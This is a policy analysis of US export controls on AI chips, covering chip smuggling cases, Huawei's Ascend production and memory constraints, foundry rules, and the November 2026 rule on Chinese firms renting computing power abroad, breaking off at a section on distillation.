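In 2025 the US government was spending little on catching chip smugglers. BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, while CNAS estimated the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases at $140 million. Prosecutions have since become more common. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments in November 2026, there have been six investigations and 17 defendants under the Trump administration, in cases involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. The statement also puts export-control fines at 18 times their level under President Biden (summarised in 黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*).

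The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on a no-sale list in June 2025. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, only in November 2026. Supplying them with anything covered by US export rules now requires a licence, which officials will presume against granting. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion without asserting that any had occurred. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation but had announced no charges by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

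Countries along the route have tightened their own rules. In 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced AI chips of American origin. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October. At eight chips per server, the two seizures come to about 800 chips, compared with Epoch's median estimate of 280,000 for 2025 alone.

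Besides its provisions on rented computing power, the BIS rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips shipped to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. BIS can now refuse a doubtful sale before the chips leave the manufacturer, which is much easier than tracing them afterwards. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. WireScreen also found Chinese companies offering restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers through Hong Kong, so some chips that enter the Chinese market may not stay there.

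### What a smuggled chip costs its buyer

Epoch estimates that the chips resell for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The price of one order in its list rose from $180 million to $230 million, a mark-up of 28 per cent, and the price of another roughly doubled, from $50 million to $103 million. A developer with $100 million could buy 4,000 H100s at the manufacturer's price but only 2,000 to 2,700 at the usual mark-up.

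Prices at the extremes are harder to interpret. Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) describes Chinese documents in which a system of 72 Blackwell chips serves as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. That is $194,000 a chip, about six times the average price per chip in the Supermicro case, but the lender may have had other security. At the low end, CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, so chips can't have been very scarce there at the time.

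Smuggled chips seem to arrive fairly quickly. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in volume around the start of 2025, and the Supermicro indictment alleges that some were on their way to China by April. A delay of a few months sets a developer back somewhat when a new generation of chips comes out every year or two, but far less than waiting for a domestic equivalent would.

The cost of losing support is harder to estimate. Nvidia says it doesn't service diverted products, so buyers have to arrange their own repairs and spare parts. This can be expensive in a large training run, because one failed chip can halt work on thousands of others until engineers replace it or reconfigure the run to work without it.

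Cluster size may be the most serious limit. A Chinese seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A training run that would take Amazon's 20,000 H100s 145 days would take more than three years on 2,400 H100s, the size of one $120 million order, and 26 years on 300. Clusters this small are useful for inference, experiments and adapting existing models, but can't train a frontier model from scratch. Epoch compares its median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents to the entire stock of the American developer xAI at the time, but xAI could use much of its stock for a single model.

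Large orders also attract attention. The $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. Even so, according to the Supermicro indictment, $510 million in servers reached China in April and May 2025. That would be nearly 29,000 H100-equivalents, more than Amazon's whole cluster. The servers allegedly passed through a network of brokers, and it is not publicly known whether one buyer ended up with most of them.

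## How did limits on chipmaking equipment shift demand to components?

Chinese companies that can't buy enough advanced chips can also make their own. Huawei designs the best-selling Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), increasingly manufactures them. But export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei has also relied on processor parts from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Chinese factories still need foreign parts and engineers to keep their machines running.

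### From wafer to AI chip

To make a chip, a factory coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive film and projects a circuit pattern onto it. Chemicals then develop the film and etch the pattern into the material underneath. The factory repeats these steps for dozens of layers, then cuts the wafer into dies, small rectangles that each hold a complete circuit.

An AI chip needs at least one logic die, which does the arithmetic, and usually several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging company mounts them side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with copper wiring far denser than a circuit board's. Epoch AI's *Huawei's roadmap to 2031* (2026) describes how far Chinese companies have got with each part of the process:

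| Step | Main Chinese companies | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | SMIC | Mass production with older lithography machines, at half the transistor density of TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips |
| HBM | CXMT, XMC | Production only beginning |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Decades of experience, and access to most of the tools |

### Printing fine lines with older machines

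Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose 193-nanometre light blurs the finest lines together. SMIC gets round this with multipatterning, which splits one dense pattern across several exposures, for instance by printing every second line and then the lines between them. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. If each extra exposure ruined 1 per cent of the dies, thirty extra exposures would ruin about 26 per cent.

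The share of dies that work is called the yield. If defects land at random, it falls exponentially with the size of the die:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. On the same production line, an 800 mm² die, close to the largest anyone can print, would have a yield of 12 per cent. Huawei seems to have made the dies in its latest chip smaller for this reason. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. At the defect density in Epoch's example, this change would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent, so each wafer would supply about twice as much working silicon. However, a smaller die has less room for arithmetic units.

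Multipatterning also has a limit. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until at least 2030, because further gains with DUV machines would need even more exposures.

### Logic dies from Taiwan

Many of the logic dies in the Ascend 910C came from TSMC, although the United States had banned sales to Huawei in 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key die in two Ascend models. In a 2026 letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote that TSMC had produced about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design company he called a front for Huawei. He wrote that Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were its own products and that Huawei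 obtained millions of them. Sophgo said in 2024 that it had never done business with Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) why a foundry can find it hard to tell what it is making. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the export limits. A customer could also have another company package the dies into something more powerful. Some contracts stopped the foundry from looking at the design file.

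In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. Under its foundry due-diligence rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip it makes with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a restricted AI chip that needs a licence for export anywhere in the world. The rule offered three ways to overcome this presumption:

- The designer is on BIS's approved list, which began with 33 companies such as Nvidia and Apple, or is an "authorised" company from Taiwan or an allied country and accepts extra reporting.
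- The foundry verifies the finished chip itself.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, by default 30 billion.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that the November 2026 rule took away the last two options for many designers. These options no longer apply if the designer or its ultimate parent company is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese-owned companies in South-East Asia from splitting an AI chip into dies small enough to stay under the transistor limit. A genuine Singaporean designer can still apply to BIS for approval.

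A company with a Chinese parent can't become an approved or authorised designer, so it now seems to need a licence for every advanced logic chip it orders from a foreign foundry, including phone chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out that the worldwide licence requirement exempts some chips that aren't meant for data centres, but a chip is presumed to be for data centres until someone shows otherwise.

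The new rule also removed doubt about whether the foundry presumption still applied. Like the headquarters test, the foundry rule's worldwide licence requirement was tied to the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, so a foundry could have argued that the presumption had lapsed. In August 2026 the committee's chairman asked BIS to rule out that argument, although as far as he knew, foundries had kept complying. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry presumption. None of this restricts SMIC's own production in China, on which Huawei depends much more heavily for the Ascend 950.

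### Why spare logic dies can't replace missing memory

BIS restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. By then Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, most of which Epoch assumes went to Huawei. The stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch expects it to run out in 2026.

Chinese firms have also bought HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Epoch tries to estimate the quantity from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It rightly calls the result highly speculative, since revenue can jump for many other reasons.

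China's own supply is small. Popa reports that only 20 to 30 per cent of the advanced HBM that CXMT makes is usable, compared with around 70 per cent at the market leader, SK Hynix. CXMT sells its product as HBM3E, but in tests it performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from a source it had not named.

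HBM is a complement to logic dies. In Epoch's model, the HBM version of the Ascend 950, called the 950DT, uses two logic dies and four memory stacks, so if packaging ruins none of them:

number of chips = the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 4)

With 960,000 memory stacks, Huawei could make 240,000 of these chips, which is about what Epoch expects Chinese memory to support in 2026. Those chips would need 480,000 logic dies. If Huawei obtained another million dies, through a foreign foundry or better yields at SMIC, it could still make only 240,000 chips without more memory stacks.

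Huawei responded by looking for a different kind of memory. The other version of the chip, the 950PR, probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type found in phones. Its memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT. This slows the chip mainly when it is writing an answer, because it has to read the model's weights again for every token (a word or part of a word). Reading a user's request takes much more arithmetic for each byte of data, so memory speed has little effect there. If a chip holds 100 gigabytes of weights and serves one user, it can write at most 16 tokens per second with the slower memory and 40 with HBM.

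Epoch's median estimate of Ascend production in 2026 is 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR or similar, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

On these figures, about two-thirds of the Ascend chips with HBM contain foreign memory. Half of all the chips do without HBM altogether.

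### Parts and servicing for chipmaking machines

A chip factory that can't import a restricted machine may buy a Chinese one instead. The Chinese manufacturer may need foreign pumps, valves or lenses to build it, so some demand moves from complete machines to parts. The effect of restricting those parts is hard to predict because Chinese toolmakers' dependence on them is poorly documented.

In April 2026, members of the US Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would restrict certain chipmaking equipment "and components therefor", according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have American officials press allied governments to restrict equipment sales to whole countries and to refuse licences for parts and servicing at listed factories.

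The Next Web reports that the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match US export controls. After that, the United States would claim authority over any chipmaking machine that contains American technology. ASML could then no longer sell China its immersion DUV machines, which SMIC uses for multipatterning.

FDD Action (2026) argues that DUV machines need constant servicing by the engineers who build them, and that ending it could make the machines that produce Huawei's chips obsolete within a few years. This forecast is plausible, but it comes from an advocacy group that supports the bill. Chinese factories could stockpile spare parts while Congress deliberates, much as they stockpiled HBM, and their own engineers would have a strong incentive to learn the repairs.

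The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. It was still before Congress on 22 July, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026).

Some demand has moved to equipment that the controls don't cover. Huawei plans to stack logic dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Most of the tools for bonding dies together are free of export controls. Besi, a leading maker of these tools, made about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the last quarter. Epoch calls this a noisy signal, and some of the machines may be for memory or other products.

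Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both dies have to work. In Epoch's phone-chip example, about half of two-die stacks would work, but with 800 mm² dies only about 1 per cent would. Huawei has therefore started with phone chips and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with much denser dies in 2028.

### Under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, but 41 per cent of a Chinese market

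Epoch counts Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 as equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

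Individual Ascend chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The first Ascend that should come close to Nvidia's late-2024 B200 is due in late 2028.

Extra memory would do less and less to help Huawei catch up with Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power. By 2028 Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to about nine times, so Nvidia's output would still be roughly 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided that year, at a cost of over $40 billion,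 it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

These forecasts depend on outside estimates of how fast CXMT will expand, from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. They also depend on how output is measured. Counting H100-equivalents probably overstates Huawei's 2026 output, because about 380,000 of its 880,000 come from the 950PR, which has slow memory, and because Huawei's software gets less out of a chip than Nvidia's does. Measuring memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic raises Huawei's 2028 output from Chinese HBM, but only from 1 to about 3 per cent of Nvidia's.

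Yet Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent of China's AI server market in 2025. This is compatible with Epoch's figure, which compares Huawei with everything Nvidia makes worldwide. The 41 per cent covers only China, where Nvidia could not legally sell its best chips. By Epoch's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's processing power and far more than an H20's, so it could compete well in China even though it would have struggled elsewhere. Chips counted as domestic can also contain foreign components. A teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

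The size of China's data centres is consistent with Epoch's production estimates. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, according to Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

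Critics argue that the controls have given Chinese suppliers customers and a reason to improve. Software is probably the best example. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because leading AI developers have spent years finding their faults, and Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips may now do the same for Huawei's.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In December 2026, however, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. This is progress, but serving a finished model is easier than training one, and Epoch notes that Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

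Memory makers have advanced as well. Less than two years after the HBM restriction, CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Huawei is about to disclose an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). However, getting from a design to production with good yields takes much more work. China was also trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, so CXMT might well have developed HBM without the restrictions, only later.

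Recent prices suggest that Chinese chipmakers already have plenty of customers. Popa reports that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent in September 2026 as memory costs rose, and that Chinese AI chipmakers can't get enough advanced memory to increase production. Memory is expensive everywhere, so the controls aren't the only cause. But while supply limits production, adding more captive customers won't increase it much. The self-sufficiency argument is therefore stronger against restrictions on finished chips, which create demand for Chinese chips, than against restrictions on equipment and HBM, which make Chinese chips harder to produce.

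How much Chinese self-sufficiency would offset the controls depends on the year. Suppose that without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2028, or nearly 10 million H100-equivalents. The million or so that Huawei would make with Chinese memory would replace about a tenth of that. The displacement rate would be even lower, because Huawei would have made some of those chips anyway. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the purchases lost in 2028, but Nvidia's output, and the amount China could have bought, would probably have grown by then too.

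## Does renting computing power abroad undo limits on chip sales?

A Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia's best chips, or enough of Huawei's, can rent computing power from a data centre in another country. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, even on chips that Nvidia could not have shipped to China. Renting has probably restored a substantial minority of the computing power that Chinese developers lost to the chip controls, though the estimates are very rough.

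### Why renting was legal when buying was not

American export law deals with things that move. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, points out that the 2018 law doesn't explicitly address remote access. A chip in a Malaysian data centre stays in Malaysia no matter who uses it. The customer sends in data and gets back a trained model, and the chip rules covered neither.

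Long before the chip controls, BIS held that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law-firm briefing. BIS reasoned the same way about software, so a foreigner could use a program on an American server as long as they couldn't download it.

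Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS, told Asia Times that "you can't import chips, but you can export your data to train your model."

BIS did have some power over renting. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that it could have attached conditions about remote users to the export licences for chips going abroad, but chose not to. It could do much less about data centres in the United States. An American company that buys chips at home isn't exporting anything, even if its parent is foreign, so Chinese companies could rent chips there too. Tan thinks they mostly went elsewhere because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on their own soil.

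### Who has been renting, and how much

According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers. Noah Tan lists other examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train models for finance and science. Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia.

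Singapore is also a base for companies that keep their chips elsewhere. Megaspeed, the Singaporean firm under investigation over smuggling, owns a Malaysian company called Speedmatrix. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore. If those chips stayed in Johor, they belong in estimates of renting, not smuggling.

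*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), the most careful public estimate, puts Chinese companies' total rentals between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million sold worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent chips to others leaves 16 million. American frontier developers use about 5 million of those, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduces the rest to about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese companies could be using all of these only if nobody else rented any, so King's upper bound is a ceiling and not a serious estimate. The lower bound comes from reported deals, and King thinks the real number is probably close to it. A simulation by the newsletter ChinaTalk gave about a million.

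Reported deals are hard to use as a lower bound. They exclude any deal that journalists didn't find, but some are for data centres that may not be running yet.

Two estimates together give some support for a figure of this size. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that chips rented abroad make up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Chinese demand to estimate a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If that total includes rented chips, they would account for about 640,000 H100-equivalents. The match could be partly luck, and all these estimates may rely on the same few news stories.

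King also calculates that even a modest amount of renting could raise China's computing power by over 60 per cent. If renting adds 670,000 H100-equivalents, that implies a starting stock of about 1.1 million, close to Epoch's count of the chips China had bought legally or made itself. Adding the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch counts as smuggled to that stock would reduce the increase to about 38 per cent.

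To get a rough displacement rate, suppose that without the controls Chinese companies would have had a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents, or 4 million. They legally had about 1.2 million, so the controls reduced their supply by 2.8 million. Renting 670,000 recovers 24 per cent of that loss, and renting a million recovers 36 per cent. The one-fifth share is a guess, and the rate is likely to be somewhat too high because ByteDance would have rented some chips abroad anyway to serve its users there.

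About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand goes to South-East Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant. The share would be 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

BIS published its rule on renting computing power on 19 November 2026 with immediate effect, but the public can comment until 19 January. BIS's announcement (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule.

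Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore.

The supplier first has to consider the end use. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to restricted companies. It doesn't ban renting as such. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that buys chips for Malaysian customers and then rents them to ByteDance needs a licence at that point. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

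The next test is where the customer has its headquarters. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in China. The location of the data centre doesn't matter for this part of the rule. Garcia Herrero notes that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland could be affected.

The limit on the amount of computing power is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A thousand H100s have about 15,800,000, so the supplier needs a licence. The operator can't avoid this by putting 500 chips in each of two data centres if the sites share resources and balance work between them as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

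An operator that was already renting out more than the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". The rule also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" claims about whether such arrangements were legal in the past, which is a concern for operators who relied on the 2009 opinion.

Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rules exempt recommendation systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. The exemption matters a lot to ByteDance, whose apps depend on these systems. But the same chips can train a language model, so someone has to check what the customer is running.

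The rule separately requires a licence for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the sales. The 2,000 H100s would therefore need a licence even if the Malaysian operator had no Chinese customers, while Microsoft could import the same chips to Johor without one. When BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed the unused control on model weights.

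### What a company can train below the limit

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which brings the limit down to some 330 chips. All three of the deals with a known size were well above it:

| Deal | Chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Kuala Lumpur | About 2,400, if each server held eight H100s | 3 |
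| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 7 |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 45 |

If 760 H100s achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each training token, so the 2.4 × 10^24 operations are enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which the 760 chips could repeat in a little over four months. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same chips more than ten years.

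The limit therefore rules out training a frontier model from scratch at one provider, but not adapting an existing open-weight model, which takes far less computation. It caps how much computing power a company can use at once but doesn't cap the total over time, so a customer could accumulate 9.6 × 10^24 operations in a year.

A company could also rent from several unconnected providers. Ten providers with 750 H100s each would supply 7,500 chips without any exceeding the limit. For inference, experiments or generating training data, this would work almost as well as having all the chips in one place, because the jobs don't depend on each other. Training a single model is much harder to split, because connections between distant sites are far slower than connections inside a data centre. Training methods that exchange results less often reduce this problem, but a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days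 would still take 42 providers, each just below the limit.

If those sites worked together closely enough, they might count as linked data centres. But each provider would see only its own part of the job, and might not be breaking the rule if it didn't know about the rest. This gap favours inference over training. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole for Nvidia chips* (2026).

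The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. Morrison Foerster describes computing power provided to restricted "companies", while Wiley describes a limit on what a data centre provides to "an entity". Ten start-ups renting 100 H100s each would put a data centre over a combined limit, but none would come close to an individual one.

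### Would a ban cost the United States its view of Chinese AI?

A cloud provider can monitor a customer or cut off its access, which a chip seller can't easily do. Noah Tan argues for restraint on this basis. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so Chinese customers may reveal how advanced their models are. The United States could also cut off access in a crisis, when it would hurt most, though Tan warns that it can use this threat only once.

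The point about visibility is right in principle, but there is little sign that the government saw much. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run. King knows of no provider that tells the government how much it rents to Chinese companies, and an estimate that ranges from 670,000 to 9 million is too imprecise to be worth protecting. If Tan is right that Chinese companies chose foreign data centres partly to avoid American intelligence, the chips affected by the November rule are also the ones the agencies could see least.

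Keeping the threat of a cutoff in reserve is a better reason not to restrict rentals yet. A Chinese developer that has built its business around rented Nvidia chips would lose a great deal if it suddenly lost access to them. Cutting it off early gives it time to adapt, and gives China more reason to produce its own chips. But a company that rents for five years can train several generations of models before anyone decides there is a crisis, and it would keep those models after a cutoff.

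### Checking customers instead

Cloud providers could keep serving Chinese customers but be required to identify them, as banks must identify account holders. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained certain large models. Noah Tan favours strict checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with an audit whenever a customer rents more than a set amount. Export officials would examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models.

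Some licences already require such checks. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers in China to screen remote users to keep out prohibited ones. Applicants must also list the intended cloud customers in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the Trump administration has imposed many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks in this way, one country or deal at a time.

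How well customer checks work as an alternative depends on the aim. An openly Chinese company with no military links would pass the check and keep its access to the chips, so identifying customers does not by itself preserve an American lead. Checks are more useful for an absolute aim, such as preventing anyone from training a model to help with cyberattacks, because a provider could refuse the few customers who look dangerous. The November rule also depends on customer checks, since an operator can't apply the headquarters test without knowing who ultimately owns its customer.

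### Objections from industry and host countries

Chip companies had already objected to the Diffusion Rule. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told BIS that the rule imposed worldwide licensing on "mainstream computing products", whatever the buyer's purpose and however small the cluster. The November rule is narrower, but part of the same complaint applies to its licences for five countries, because buyers with no Chinese customers need them too. Nvidia argues that foreign developers who use American chips stay dependent on American technology. The usual reply is that these developers also use the chips to catch up.

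The early costs look large. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Malaysia alone attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), and projects that rely on Chinese demand are now at risk. Banks are exposed too. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans to South-East Asian data centres since 2023, and the region's own banks are the largest known lenders.

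China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted rare-earth exports, and both sides then suspended these measures for a year. Garcia Herrero notes that this truce ends on 10 January, five weeks before the deadline for existing rental services.

### Can BIS enforce it?

Cloud providers have to do much of the work, tracing a customer's ownership through companies that may exist mainly to hide it. Noah Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that BIS was already struggling to police physical exports. Renting leaves even less to inspect than smuggling servers does, because a rental contract can change hands without any machine passing through customs.

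BIS can, however, put strong pressure on the operators themselves. A data centre that loses access to new American chips will soon have little to offer its customers, so a large operator has good reason to comply. The rule also allows penalties, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has so far cooperated. Within days of the Entity List decision, its investment agency was preparing to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and the other five companies. Smaller operators that already have all the chips they want are harder to deter, since losing future supplies matters less to them.

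The *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS more direct authority by letting it regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, not only the item's movement. BIS could then apply licence requirements and penalties to the rental service itself, even if the chips arrived years ago. The U.S. House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate, where an earlier version had stalled, and was still pending in late June. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

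The Act would also cover data centres in the United States. The November rule seems to leave these out, because chips that never go abroad are not exports. Under the rule, a Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor may still be able to rent the same chips in Virginia, though American agencies could at least watch more easily how it uses them there.

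## How much capability can distillation transfer?

A Chinese developer that can't buy or rent enough chips can still collect answers from an American model and train its own model on them. This kind of distillation partly substitutes for computing power, because the American company's chips produced the answers. It can transfer particular skills, such as writing software, quickly and cheaply. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their overall progress it explains, and the evidence that it is the main cause is weak.

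### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

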